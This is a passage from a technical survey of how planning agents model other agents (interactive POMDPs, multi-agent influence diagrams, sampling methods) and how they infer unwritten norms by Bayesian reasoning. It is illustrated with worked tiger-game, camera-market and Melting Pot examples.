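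Treating a rival as noise makes the agent's observations less reliable as they age, because the rival may have interfered unseen since. It also stops the agent from learning about the rival. If the agent's transition probabilities give the rival a fixed 0.2 chance of buying a camera that drops to 150 euros, the agent will still expect 0.2 after the rival has bought every such camera. The agent could instead start with a Beta distribution over that probability and update it by counting the rival's purchases. This works for a rival with fixed habits, but works badly for one that has just learned something or that adjusts its bids to the agent's own.

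### One listener, two doors

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi explain the difference with the tiger game, a standard test problem for POMDPs. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. On each turn it can listen or open a door. Listening gives a reward of −1, opening the prize door gives 10, and opening the tiger door gives −100. When the agent listens, it hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time.

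If the agent believes with probability p that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p). This equals the −1 for listening when p = 0.9, so with one turn left the agent should open that door only if p is above 0.9.

| Growls heard | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −45 |
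| One, from the left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Two, both from the left | 0.97 | 6.7 |

By Bayes' rule, the last belief is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97. Listening is therefore still the best choice after one growl, but a second matching growl makes opening worthwhile.

We now add a second agent as noise. On each turn it opens the left door with probability 0.1, the right door with probability 0.1, and otherwise listens. Whenever a door opens, the tiger moves to a random side before the next turn. After one growl the first agent's belief is 0.85, but by the second growl there is a 0.2 probability that the second agent has opened a door, which lowers the belief to 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78. The second growl then raises it to only 0.95, and the expected reward for opening a door is 4.8 instead of 6.7.

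### Putting the other agent into the state

An interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, takes the other agent out of the transition probabilities and makes it part of what the agent has beliefs about. For an agent i that shares its surroundings with one other agent j, it is a tuple ⟨ISᵢ, A, Tᵢ, Ωᵢ, Oᵢ, Rᵢ⟩:

- ISᵢ is the set of interactive states. Each one pairs a physical state s with a model m of agent j.
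- A is the set of joint actions, one action for each agent.
- Tᵢ(s, a, s′) is the probability that joint action a moves the physical state from s to s′.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that i can make, and Oᵢ(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o when a has led to s′.
- Rᵢ is i's reward, which depends on the interactive state and the joint action.

The models of j come in two kinds. A subintentional model predicts j's actions without assuming that j has aims. One example is a small state machine, such as one that cuts the price by 5 per cent every second day. Another is the no-information model, which assigns equal probability to each of j's actions. Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee had used this model in the Recursive Modeling Method, an earlier scheme in which agents model one another's models. The I-POMDP adds belief updates and planning over many steps to that method.

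An intentional model gives j its own beliefs, preferences and senses, and assumes that j chooses rationally. It takes this kind of model to describe a seller who needs the money by Friday and thinks nobody else is interested in the camera.

The I-POMDP makes two assumptions that protect the agents' autonomy. Under model non-manipulability, no agent's action can directly change another agent's model, so agent i can influence what j believes only by changing something that j observes. Under model non-observability, no agent can see another's model, so i has to infer j's beliefs and preferences. The first assumption fits agents built on language models less well. A seller's message may contain an instruction that changes a badly protected buyer's goals, whereas the I-POMDP lets j's beliefs change but holds its preferences fixed.

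After each turn, i updates its belief in four steps:

1. For every interactive state it considers possible, it solves j's model to predict j's action.
2. It works out how the joint action would change the physical state.
3. It works out what j would then observe, and how j's own beliefs would change.
4. It weights each result by how well it fits what i itself observed, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one.

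As a formula,

b′(s′, m′) = β Σ b(s, m) Σ P(aⱼ | m) Tᵢ(s, a, s′) Oᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ) Σ Oⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ) τ(m, aⱼ, oⱼ, m′).

The three sums run over the earlier interactive states, j's possible actions and j's possible observations. The term τ is 1 if model m becomes m′ when j takes action aⱼ and observes oⱼ, and 0 otherwise. β is the rescaling factor.

Since j may also be modelling i, the beliefs could nest forever, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the depth. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of j, a level-2 agent has beliefs about models up to level 1, and so on. This makes the calculation finite, but an agent, whatever its level, can fail to predict an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does. A perfectly optimal agent would have to model the other agent modelling it, which leads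 to the same kind of self-reference as Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

### What a creak reveals

In the two-agent tiger game, agent i can hear the door creak when agent j opens it. If j opens the right-hand door, i hears a creak from the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise either a creak from the left or silence. If j listens, i hears silence with probability 0.9.

Suppose i has heard one growl from the left, so its belief that the tiger is there is 0.85, and it expects j to open each door with probability 0.1. It listens again and hears a second growl from the left. If it hears no creak, the tiger has probably not moved, so the belief rises to 0.97 and opening is worth 6.6, almost as much as if i were alone. If it also hears a creak from the right, the probability that j opened a door rises from 0.2 to 0.61. The belief is then just under 0.90 and opening is worth −1.4, so i should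 listen again. If i were certain that j had opened a door, the first growl would be irrelevant and the belief would be back at 0.85.

Agent i can also use the creak to predict what j will do next. Having just opened a door, j does not know where the tiger is now and will listen for the next two turns, so i can count on two undisturbed turns. If i hears two matching growls in that time, it should open the opposite door, even if it avoided that door before. An agent that treats j as noise cannot plan this way, because it expects the same interference on every turn.

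A nested model is also useful before j does anything. If i knows that j starts with no information, it can predict that j will listen on the first turn, reach a belief of 0.85 for one side, and listen again. On the third turn, j is likely to open a door only if the two growls it heard matched, which has probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. The nested model therefore assigns interference a probability of 0, 0 and about 0.75 over the first three turns, while the noise model assigns it 0.2 on every turn. With the nested model, i can trust its first two growls fully and has good reason to act on them before j moves the tiger.

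Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi worked out a harder case, in which i starts with no idea what j believes. After one turn, i predicts that j will listen with probability 0.966, while the noise model's prediction stays at 0.8. Both methods are worth the same to i with one turn to play, but the I-POMDP is worth more with two, and the gap is wider with three. In these comparisons, however, i is uncertain only about j's beliefs. It benefits greatly from knowing j's payoffs, hearing and time horizon exactly, none of which a newcomer to a market knows about a seller.

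### Best response or equilibrium

An I-POMDP agent predicts what the others will do and picks its best response. Game theorists more often look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object that a game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and that an equilibrium gives no guidance when the other agents do not follow it. Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, add that the standard concept does not account for agents that deviate together, as people often do.

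Suppose two buyers each want one of two identical cameras, and getting one is worth 100 to either buyer after paying the price. Both listings close tonight, and each buyer can commit to only one. If both choose the same listing, each has an even chance of getting the camera, for an expected value of 50. In two equilibria the buyers choose different listings, but nothing in the game determines which buyer should take which. In a third, each buyer chooses either listing with equal probability and has an expected value of 75.

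If the agent believes with probability q that its rival will take the first listing, choosing the second is worth 50 + 50q. When q is 0.9, that is 95, compared with 75 for the random equilibrium, which earns the same whatever the rival does. But if the prediction is wrong and the rival takes the first listing only one time in ten, choosing the second is worth 55. Best response is therefore the better rule for an agent with real evidence about the others, and most of its risk comes from overconfidence. For an agent with no evidence, q is 0.5 and every choice is worth 75.

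The two approaches may be closer than they look, since agents that keep learning about each other could settle into an equilibrium. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi left open whether I-POMDP agents do so, and under what conditions.

### Drawing the dependencies

Influence diagrams are a graphical way of handling the same problems. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended them from one decision maker to several. In a multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, ovals stand for chance events, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for utilities. Each decision and utility belongs to a particular agent. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

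In one example, Alice wants to build a patio with a sea view, but a tree in Bob's garden blocks the view. She can poison the tree. Bob cannot see her do this, but he can see whether the tree looks sick and may pay for a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build, knowing whether the doctor came but not how the tree is doing.

The diagram shows which decisions depend on which others. Alice cannot judge whether poisoning the tree is worthwhile without knowing when Bob would call the doctor. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's strategy, because the state of the tree already contains everything that matters to his choice. Koller and Milch call Bob's decision strategically relevant to Alice's, and they give a test for finding such dependence from the graph. An algorithm can then solve for Bob's decision first, then the patio decision, and finally the poison decision.

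An agent may still need to know another agent's strategy after seeing its action. In a simple card game, one player sees a card and bets, and the other sees only the bet. The second player needs to know the first player's strategy to work out what the bet reveals about the card. Similarly, a low asking price may mean that the seller is in a hurry or that the camera is faulty, and the buyer can't tell which without some idea of how sellers set their prices.

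Breaking a game into parts greatly reduces the computation needed to solve it. Koller and Milch tested this on a game in which a road reaches plots of land from north to south, and each owner chooses what to build after seeing what stands immediately to the north. With four owners and three types of building, a standard method would need a table of more than 10²⁷ entries. Their algorithm solved the game for 34 owners in about an hour and 21 minutes, because each owner's decision depended only on those of the owners across the road and directly to the south. A market where every bid affects every other bid would be harder to divide in this way.

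The solution is a Nash equilibrium, so it has the problems described above. If there are several equilibria, the algorithm returns an arbitrary one. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) added stricter definitions that rule out some equilibria, such as those that rest on threats an agent would not carry out. The paper came with software to compute the equilibria that remain. Using a MAID also means assuming that all the agents are playing the game in the diagram and know that they are.

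*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) drops that last assumption because it fails in open systems, where agents may be wrong about the game or each other. A network of influence diagrams, or NID, is a graph in which every node, called a block, is itself a MAID and represents one mental model. Inside a block, a special chance node holds an agent's probabilities for which block another agent is using to decide. The links between blocks can form loops, so a NID can represent "I believe that you believe that I believe" directly, whereas a finite I-POMDP has to end the chain at level 0.

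Gal and Pfeffer's example involves two baseball managers, each of whom thinks the other will probably follow the advice of outside experts. The two camera buyers can be in the same position. Suppose the platform marks the first listing as recommended, and each buyer thinks the other will follow the recommendation with probability 0.7 and reason for itself with probability 0.3. Choosing the second listing then seems worth at least 85, and choosing the first at most 65. In fact both buyers reason for themselves, so both choose the second listing and each can expect only 50. A NID represents each agent's beliefs separately from what actually happens, so a designer can use it to predict this mistake.

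NIDs also separate what an agent should do from what it will do. A NID equilibrium contains a best-response strategy for each decision and an "actually played" strategy, which can mix the best response with other behaviour. If a buyer's owner overrides the agent one time in five and takes the recommended listing, the best response is still the second listing, but the actually played strategy chooses it with probability 0.8. The other agents respond to the actually played strategy. This removes much of the objection to equilibrium, though someone still has to supply probabilities such as the 0.7 and the one in five.

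In a test against unfamiliar opponents, a network of influence diagrams (NID) for rock-paper-scissors beat the top programs from a competition for automatic players. A Bayesian game, the standard tool in economics for players with private information, could in principle represent everything a NID can, but it may be exponentially larger.

### The price of nesting

Modelling other agents explicitly takes a lot of computation. If i considers M models of j at each of l levels, solving its I-POMDP means solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is about a thousand. Even one ordinary POMDP is hard to solve. Like I-POMDPs, ordinary POMDPs are PSPACE-hard for a finite horizon, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and any amount of time. For an infinite horizon, both are undecidable, so no algorithm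 can solve every case.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, approximate the full belief with a set of sampled states, each containing a sample of what j might believe, and so on down the levels. This lets the agent focus on the more likely possibilities, but the number of samples still grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. With 100 samples per level, two levels require 10,000 samples and three require a million.

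Hoang and Low reduce the computation by simplifying the model of the other agent. In their I-POMDP Lite, agent i can be uncertain about the state but assumes that j sees it perfectly and that j thinks i does too, so i can predict j with a nested MDP. At level 0, an agent assumes that the other acts at random. At higher levels, it assumes that the other reasons at one of the levels below its own. The computation this prediction needs grows linearly with the depth of reasoning and the length of the plan, whereas in a full I-POMDP it grows exponentially.

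Hoang and Low compared the full I-POMDP with I-POMDP Lite in competitive games with ten states. They used one opponent with the same limited sight as the players, which fitted the full I-POMDP's assumptions, and another that could see everything, which fitted I-POMDP Lite's assumptions.

| Method | Turns planned ahead | Planning time | Score against limited sight | Score against full sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
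| I-POMDP | 2 | 177 seconds | 13.3 | −37.9 |
| I-POMDP | 3 | Ran out of memory | – | – |
| I-POMDP Lite | 3 | 0.45 seconds | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| I-POMDP Lite | 10 | 24 seconds | 17.4 | 24.7 |

I-POMDP Lite, which needs less computation, did better than the full I-POMDP even against the opponent that suited the full version. Hoang and Low attribute this partly to I-POMDP Lite planning further ahead, though a version that planned only one turn ahead still scored 15.2 against that opponent. They also think it is safer to overestimate what an opponent can see than to underestimate it. The full I-POMDP assumed an opponent that could see only part of the game, and it lost heavily to one that saw everything.

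I-POMDP Lite simplifies prediction by assuming that the other agents can observe the full state. Proofs show that the loss from a wrong prediction grows at most in proportion to the size of the error, and that the simplification works best when all the agents have accurate senses. Trade often doesn't meet this condition. If the state includes the buyer's reservation price of 300 euros, I-POMDP Lite assumes that the seller knows it, and will probably predict that the seller holds out for nearly that much. Bargaining therefore needs models in which the seller has to guess the buyer's reservation price.

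### Counting instead of naming

With many agents, the computation needed for prediction also depends on how many of them the predicting agent tries to tell apart. Suppose a buyer faces 40 rivals, each of whom can bid on one of two cameras or do nothing. The rivals have 3⁴⁰ joint actions, or about 10¹⁹, but the buyer cares only how many rivals bid on each camera, and there are 861 possible pairs of counts.

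*Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (Sonu, Chen and Doshi, 2015) builds this shortcut into the I-POMDP. Its method sorts agents by "frame", which covers an agent's abilities and preferences but not its beliefs, and counts how many agents of each frame take each action. In the test problem, police assign two units of riot troops among three protest sites. The outcome at a site depends on how many peaceful and disruptive protestors gather there, not on who they are. The method also ignores actions that are irrelevant in context, such as protestors moving between two other sites.

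The ordinary I-POMDP took 2,480 seconds to plan three turns ahead with five protestors. The counting version took 18 seconds and achieved exactly the same expected value. When Sonu and colleagues also sampled the observations, they could plan for more than 1,000 protestors in about four and a half hours.

The method stores a separate belief about each agent and assumes that, given the physical state, knowing one agent's model does not help infer another's. This is doubtful for internet agents, many of which may run on the same language model. If a new version of that model makes one buyer more aggressive, it probably makes thousands more aggressive on the same day, and a forecast that treats them as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty in the total. Sonu and colleagues note that extra models could represent such correlations, but their experiment did not include any.

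### When agents come and go

The set of protestors was also fixed, but in an open system the agent has to predict which others will be present. Eck, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems*, studied robots that fight wildfires and leave from time to time to refill their tanks. Adding a "present or absent" variable to the state for each of 40 neighbours makes the state space 2⁴⁰ (more than a trillion) times larger. Eck and colleagues instead put the variable inside the model of each neighbour, so the problem grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours.

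They then reduced the number of models by borrowing from opinion polling. The agent models a random sample of its neighbours in detail and assumes that the rest behave in the same proportions. For N neighbours of one frame, the sample n has to satisfy

n ≥ N x² / (N − 1 + x²), with x = t / (2e).

Here e is the largest acceptable error in the share of neighbours that take a given action, and t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 2 for 95 per cent confidence. With 50 neighbours, the agent has to model 34 of them to keep the error within 0.1, or 18 to keep it within 0.2.

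Eck and colleagues simulated 40 to 50 firefighters of two types in five layouts. Each agent planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many random futures and concentrates on the promising ones. These agents earned significantly more reward than agents that planned as if they could see everything in four layouts, and did equally well in the fifth. An older I-POMDP method had not produced a usable plan for even ten agents after almost a week.

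In every layout but the simplest, the agents did better when they modelled fewer neighbours. Planning time was fixed at 5 or 20 seconds, so modelling fewer neighbours left time to simulate more possible futures. This suggests that designers of agents that must act quickly should keep their models of others simple, even when better ones are available.

Fifty agents are few by the standards of the internet, but the sampling formula scales much better than the experiment. For an error of 0.1 it asks for about 90 models out of 1,000 neighbours, and about 100 out of a million. Population size is therefore a smaller obstacle than it seems. The assumptions behind the formula are a greater one:

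- The agent needs a random sample, which requires something like a complete list of the others. The sellers that a search page shows first are not a random sample.
- It needs a separate sample for every frame, and has to know which frame each agent belongs to. An agent of unknown design does not come with a label.
- The formula covers only the error from looking at a sample. It assumes that the agent predicts each sampled neighbour correctly.
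- An error of 0.1 can hide a rare kind of agent completely. If 3 per cent of sellers are frauds, an estimate of zero is well within the limit.

Eck and colleagues also let agents leave and return but did not let new ones join. Newcomers are harder to handle than returning agents because the other agents have no record of them.

Counting and sampling therefore work better for predicting the crowd than for predicting the agent's trading partner. The camera buyer can simply count rival buyers, since it makes no difference which of them outbids it. But it matters very much which seller it pays, so it should put most of its effort into one careful model of that seller.

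### Using learned models to build the hypotheses

All these methods start from a list of possible models of the other agent, which someone has to write. In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to pick out the hypotheses worth checking. In their grid world, one agent wants to bring two of ten blocks together, which gives 45 possible goals, and a second agent is either helping or hindering. To tell which, an observer has to work out what the second agent thinks the first one wants.

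Checking all 90 combinations gives the exact answer, but with the network's suggestions, the observer did about as well by checking only six. The network's guess about the first agent's goal was right only about 17 per cent of the time, but the explicit calculation afterwards weeded out the bad suggestions. Both agents were simulated planners whose possible goals were known in advance, so the observer did not have to list what a stranger might want, which is the hard part of the internet case.

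Large language models could help with that part, since they encode a lot of information about what sellers and buyers tend to want. Work from 2026 has produced some of the methods needed. *Pinductor*, the system in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), uses a language model's background knowledge to build a POMDP from a task description and some recorded observations, then passes it to an ordinary planner. It performed comparably to an earlier method that had access to the hidden states. However, its models describe the agent's surroundings and do not include other agents with beliefs.

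*Belief-State Engine* (2026) instead tracks the probabilities in a Bayesian filter outside the language model, which receives only the current belief when it has to decide. The camera buyer's language model would then receive "probability that this seller is honest: 0.4" in place of a long and possibly persuasive conversation. The paper argues that this change addresses several common failures, including committing to a conclusion too early. It covers only a single agent in a stable environment and names the interactive POMDP as a next step. It notes that with several agents, the language model would have to help select an equilibrium as well as a best response, which brings back the old dispute.

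*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) comes closer to nested modelling, because players in these games have to work out what the others are hiding. The agents keep an explicit belief that a person can inspect, but the language model still makes part of the decision, so the action is not guaranteed to be the best response to the belief, as it is in an I-POMDP. An auditor can still check whether a bad move came from a wrong belief or from a poor choice based on a correct one.

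None of the three systems solves a full I-POMDP with models written by a language model, and one that did would still need the extra computation that nesting requires. An agent can avoid much of that computation where people and programs follow shared rules. If nearly every seller in the market treats an accepted price as final, the buyer can use that norm to predict what the next seller will do, without modeling that seller's mind separately.

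## Inferring unwritten norms from what others do

An agent can use a norm to predict how strangers will behave only if it knows the norm. No one tells a newcomer the unwritten norms, so it has to infer which ones others follow, if any, from what they do, what they avoid and sometimes how bystanders react. This is hard because most behaviour has more than one explanation. For example, buyers who never reopen an accepted price may be following a norm, or they may have no reason to haggle.

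Suppose a delivery robot is new to a warehouse where it could take a shortcut through a zone marked with paint. The robot starts with a probability of 0.1 that the norm "do not enter the marked zone" exists. It assumes that other robots take the shortcut 50 per cent of the time if the norm does not exist and 5 per cent of the time if it does. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here to the odds, the probability that the norm exists divided by the probability that it does not. Each observation multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if the norm exists divided by its probability if it does not.

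| What the robot sees | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0.10 |
| Five robots go around the zone | 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 for each | 0.73 |
| A sixth robot drives through it | 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Another robot sanctions the sixth | 0.6 / 0.01 = 60 | 0.94 |

The violation undoes most of the effect of the five avoidances. The sanction more than offsets this, because robots rarely sanction one another for breaking a rule that does not exist. If no one had reacted to the violation, the last ratio would have been 0.4 / 0.99 and the belief would have fallen back to 0.10.

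People seem to reason in a similar way. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 people about a diner who leaves a tray on the table and a pedestrian who drops litter. After the violation, participants thought a norm against it was less likely to exist, but they thought it more likely again if a bystander objected. Their judgements about littering had a correlation of 0.93 with a model in which both norms and personal desires drive behaviour, compared with 0.77 for a desires-only model and 0.46 for a norms-only model. For the tray, the desires-only model fitted as well as the full one.

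### Where the likelihoods come from

The result depends heavily on the assumed likelihoods, so a designer needs a way to obtain them. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, derive them from a simple model of how agents choose a route. With probability c, an agent discards every route that would break the norm and picks at random from the rest. Otherwise it picks at random from all the routes. The probability of seeing a given type of route is therefore

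P(route | norm) = c × (its share of the compliant routes) + (1 − c) × (its share of all routes).

Avoidance is strong evidence of a norm only when agents would otherwise often have done the thing they avoid. With two routes, one of them through the marked zone, and c = 0.9, the probability of avoiding the zone under the norm is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, as in the example. If there are ten routes and only one crosses the zone, the probability is 0.99 with the norm and 0.9 without it. Five avoidances then raise the belief that the norm exists only from 0.10 to 0.15.

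An agent may be punished for reasons unrelated to any norm, with a small probability q. If D is the detection probability, a sanction follows a violation with probability q + (1 − q) × D and any other act with probability q. Setting q to 0.01 and D to 0.6 gives the table's values of 0.6 (rounded) and 0.01.

Earlier methods used only one kind of evidence. Some looked for sanctions and inferred what had triggered them, which fails where nearly everyone complies. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020), a workshop paper that dates from 2013, uses compliance as evidence. Its observer infers an agent's goal, generates other plans that would have achieved it, and looks for what the agents always avoid. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change in London but never do, the observer concludes that changing there is forbidden. In the basic version, a single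 traveller who changes in London makes the observer drop that prohibition permanently, so the method works only if no one breaks the norms.

Cranefield and colleagues compared their method with both approaches on a network of 35 places, where seven real norms were hidden among 1,932 candidates. The observer compared each candidate with the hypothesis that there were no norms at all, and then followed about 18 of the likeliest. Precision was the percentage of its own planned journeys that complied with the real norms. Recall was the percentage of compliant journeys that it still considered allowed. These were the averages after it had watched 20 journeys:

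| Journeys that disregard the norms | Bayesian: precision / recall | Learning from sanctions: precision / recall | Comparing plans: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The older methods ended up ruling out almost every journey, including those that broke no norm. The Bayesian observer did far better, but about a third of its own journeys still broke a real norm. The test also favoured it, because the simulated travellers chose their routes exactly as its formula assumes.

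### Norm-augmented Markov games

Trading agents pursue rewards and affect one another, unlike travellers on a network, who only choose routes. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) therefore build norm inference into a Markov game.

In their norm-augmented Markov game, a norm ν is a function that takes an agent's history, the states it has passed through and its actions in them, and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for a violation. Each agent begins with a prior belief about which norms the whole group follows most of the time, and updates it as the game goes on. It also has a cost C(ν) for violating each norm. Its reward becomes

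R′ = R − Σ P(ν | h) × C(ν) × ν(h),

where R is the ordinary reward, h is the history and the sum runs over all candidate norms. This resembles the penalty calculation in a normative MDP, with the agent's belief in the norm in place of the detection probability. But C is not a fine. It is a reluctance to break norms that the designer builds in, and it applies even when no one is watching.

Suppose the camera buyer could save 50 euros by reopening a settled price, and its violation cost is 60. If it assigns the norm a probability of 0.73, the expected cost is about 44, which is less than the saving, so it reopens the price. At a probability of 0.94, the expected cost is about 56, so it keeps the settled price.

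Norms come in two forms:

- A prohibition lists a set of actions and the effect that makes them violations. One example forbids moving onto a cell that holds apples in another agent's territory.
- An obligation has a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. When the river is more than 30 per cent polluted, for example, an agent in the cleaner role must clean it within 20 steps.

Planning for every future deadline would be difficult, so the agents switch between two modes. In the reward-oriented mode, an agent seeks reward and respects prohibitions but ignores obligations. Once an obligation's precondition holds, the agent switches to the obligation-oriented mode and looks for the most efficient way to fulfil the obligation without breaking a prohibition. It handles multiple obligations in the order they arose. The drawback is that it never plans for obligations in advance. A camera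 buyer that worked like this would accept a price without considering that acceptance starts a 24-hour payment deadline.

### Acting on an uncertain norm

The experiments had 68 candidate norms, which can combine into 2⁶⁸ sets, or about 3 × 10²⁰. To avoid averaging over all these sets, Oldenburg and Tan's agents use one of two shortcuts. With thresholding, an agent follows only the norms to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.95. With sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, follows them for 10 or 15 steps, and then draws again.

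The two shortcuts can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the camera buyer believes in the settled-price norm with probability 0.94, which is just below the threshold. With thresholding, it reopens the price. With sampling, it respects the norm 94 per cent of the time. Under the expected-cost formula, it always respects the norm, since compliance is worthwhile at any belief above 50/60, or 0.83. A fixed threshold therefore suits only one ratio of gain to cost, and a designer who worries about serious violations should set it lower. Oldenburg and Tan suggest sampling because it lets agents explore. But these agents learn only from what others do, so an agent that tries out a norm provides evidence only to the others.

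### Assuming that everyone knows the norms

The learner updates its beliefs by calculating how likely the others' actions would be if a given norm were in force. It runs its own planner from their position to get a value Q for each action, and assumes that they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). Breaking a norm lowers Q, so violations are less likely if the norm exists.

Suppose two moves are equally good, except that one would break a norm with a violation cost of 1. Other agents would choose the norm-breaking move half the time if the norm didn't exist and 27 per cent of the time if it did. Each time the learner sees an agent avoid that move, the odds that the norm exists are multiplied by 1.46, so it needs to see 16 avoidances to go from the experiments' starting belief of 0.05 to the 0.95 threshold.

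Oldenburg and Tan call their central simplification shared normativity. The learner assumes that all the other agents follow one set of norms and already know it. It can therefore combine everything it sees into a single belief, without modeling what each agent thinks the norms are. An interactive POMDP would have to represent those beliefs, along with each agent's beliefs about the others. The assumption is wrong whenever some of the other agents are also newcomers who don't yet know the norms. The learner then treats their mistakes as evidence against a norm and their guesses as evidence for one.

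The learner also updates each norm separately, as if it were the only one in force. This mean-field approximation replaces a calculation over 3 × 10²⁰ sets of norms with 68 small calculations.

### What the agents learned

The experiments took place in Melting Pot, a simulator from DeepMind. Agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat and lose 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and more slowly as the river gets dirtier, so the whole group benefits if someone cleans it. Each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". None of the agents used sanctions. Oldenburg and Tan ran every condition 13 times.

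In the first experiment, one learner spent 300 steps watching three experienced agents that followed two prohibitions and three obligations. The learner acquired most of these norms in that time, whereas methods that learn by trial and error without a model of the world need millions of steps. The exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, to which the learner assigned an average probability of only 0.4 by the end.

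Here, precision is the share of the learner's accepted norms that were in force, and recall is the share of the norms in force that the learner accepted.

| Norms in force | Precision after 75 steps | Recall after 75 steps | Precision after 300 steps | Recall after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

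With five norms in force, the learner identified about four of them, but also inferred roughly nine that did not exist. It also inferred about nine false norms when only one real norm was in force, so precision is higher in the last row mainly because there were more real norms to find. Watching for longer raised recall but lowered precision, so more observation alone would not have solved the problem.

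A second experiment compared groups in which the three experienced agents followed all five norms with groups in which they followed none. With the norms, the group's total reward kept rising and few apple fields dried out, whereas the fields dried out quickly without them. The cleaning duties helped most, while bans on picking apples in sparse areas had little effect. However, three of the four agents in each group knew the norms from the start, so the benefit came mostly from the norms and is weak evidence of how well the learner inferred them.

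The third experiment tested whether norms survive when the population changes. Six agents, two in each role, had limited lifespans, and when one died, a newcomer with almost no belief in any norm replaced it. Three experienced agents provided the norms at the start. The ban on eating too many apples survived even with lifespans of 50 steps. The obligations did not reliably survive with lifespans of 600 steps, although a single learner had picked up most of them in 300 steps.

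One reason is that a newcomer could learn a role's duties from only one other agent. Another is that an agent dropped a half-finished duty if the next sampling draw left it out. An agent that believes in a duty with probability 0.8 and needs three consecutive draws to finish it will succeed only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The others then see more failures, believe in the duty less and drop it more often.

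In the last experiment, three learners developed shared norms without any experienced agents present. At first only some of the learners believed in a given norm, but later all three did. In eight of the 13 runs, they came to believe a useful norm, that egalitarians must clean the river. They also came to believe that no one may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty (eight runs) and that no one may move while facing east (six runs).

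The set-up makes such results likely. With 68 candidates at a starting probability of 0.05, an agent's first draw contains an average of 3.4 norms chosen by chance. The other agents see it comply and, because they assume that it knows the norms, take its behaviour as evidence that those norms exist. Groups can also form norms through punishment, but here norms formed from a few chance draws and the assumption of shared normativity.

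False norms like these matter more in settings where mistakes are serious, such as medicine. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) applies a similar method to medical practice and notes that such learners may acquire useless or even irrational norms, so it adds an external check called "practice verification".

### Three kinds of mistake

Some of the learner's false norms came from situations that the agents avoided for other reasons. For example, it concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, but the river rarely got that dirty because the cleaner kept cleaning it. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The route-choice formula partly guards against these errors, because it gives little weight to agents avoiding an action they would seldom have taken anyway.

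A learner can also make the opposite mistake and miss a duty because it is hard to fulfil. The farmer had a duty to pay the cleaner, but had to chase the cleaner around the grid to do so and often failed. Suppose that buyers in the camera market have a duty to leave ratings, but the rating page works so badly that only 40 per cent manage it, and that 5 per cent would leave a rating even if they had no duty to. A newcomer with a prior of 0.05 that the duty exists sees two buyers leave ratings and three leave none. If it assumes that buyers who have the duty succeed 95 per cent of the time, its belief falls to 0.003. If it knows the true rate of 40 per cent, its belief rises to 0.46. The learner therefore needs to know how hard each duty is to fulfil, as well as how often agents fulfil it.

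Overlapping rules cause a third problem. If agents never move when the river is more than 40 per cent dirty, they also never move when it is more than 50 per cent dirty, and the learner accepts both rules. A full Bayesian calculation would take into account that the broader rule already explains the evidence, but the mean-field approximation counts all the evidence in favour of each rule. This is fairly harmless when one rule contains the other, since an agent that follows the broader rule already follows the narrower one. It is more harmful when the rules only partly overlap. A buyer that sees others stop sending messages after a seller accepts might infer both that it may not reopen the price and that it may not send any message at all, and then fail to ask about delivery.

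### Common or required

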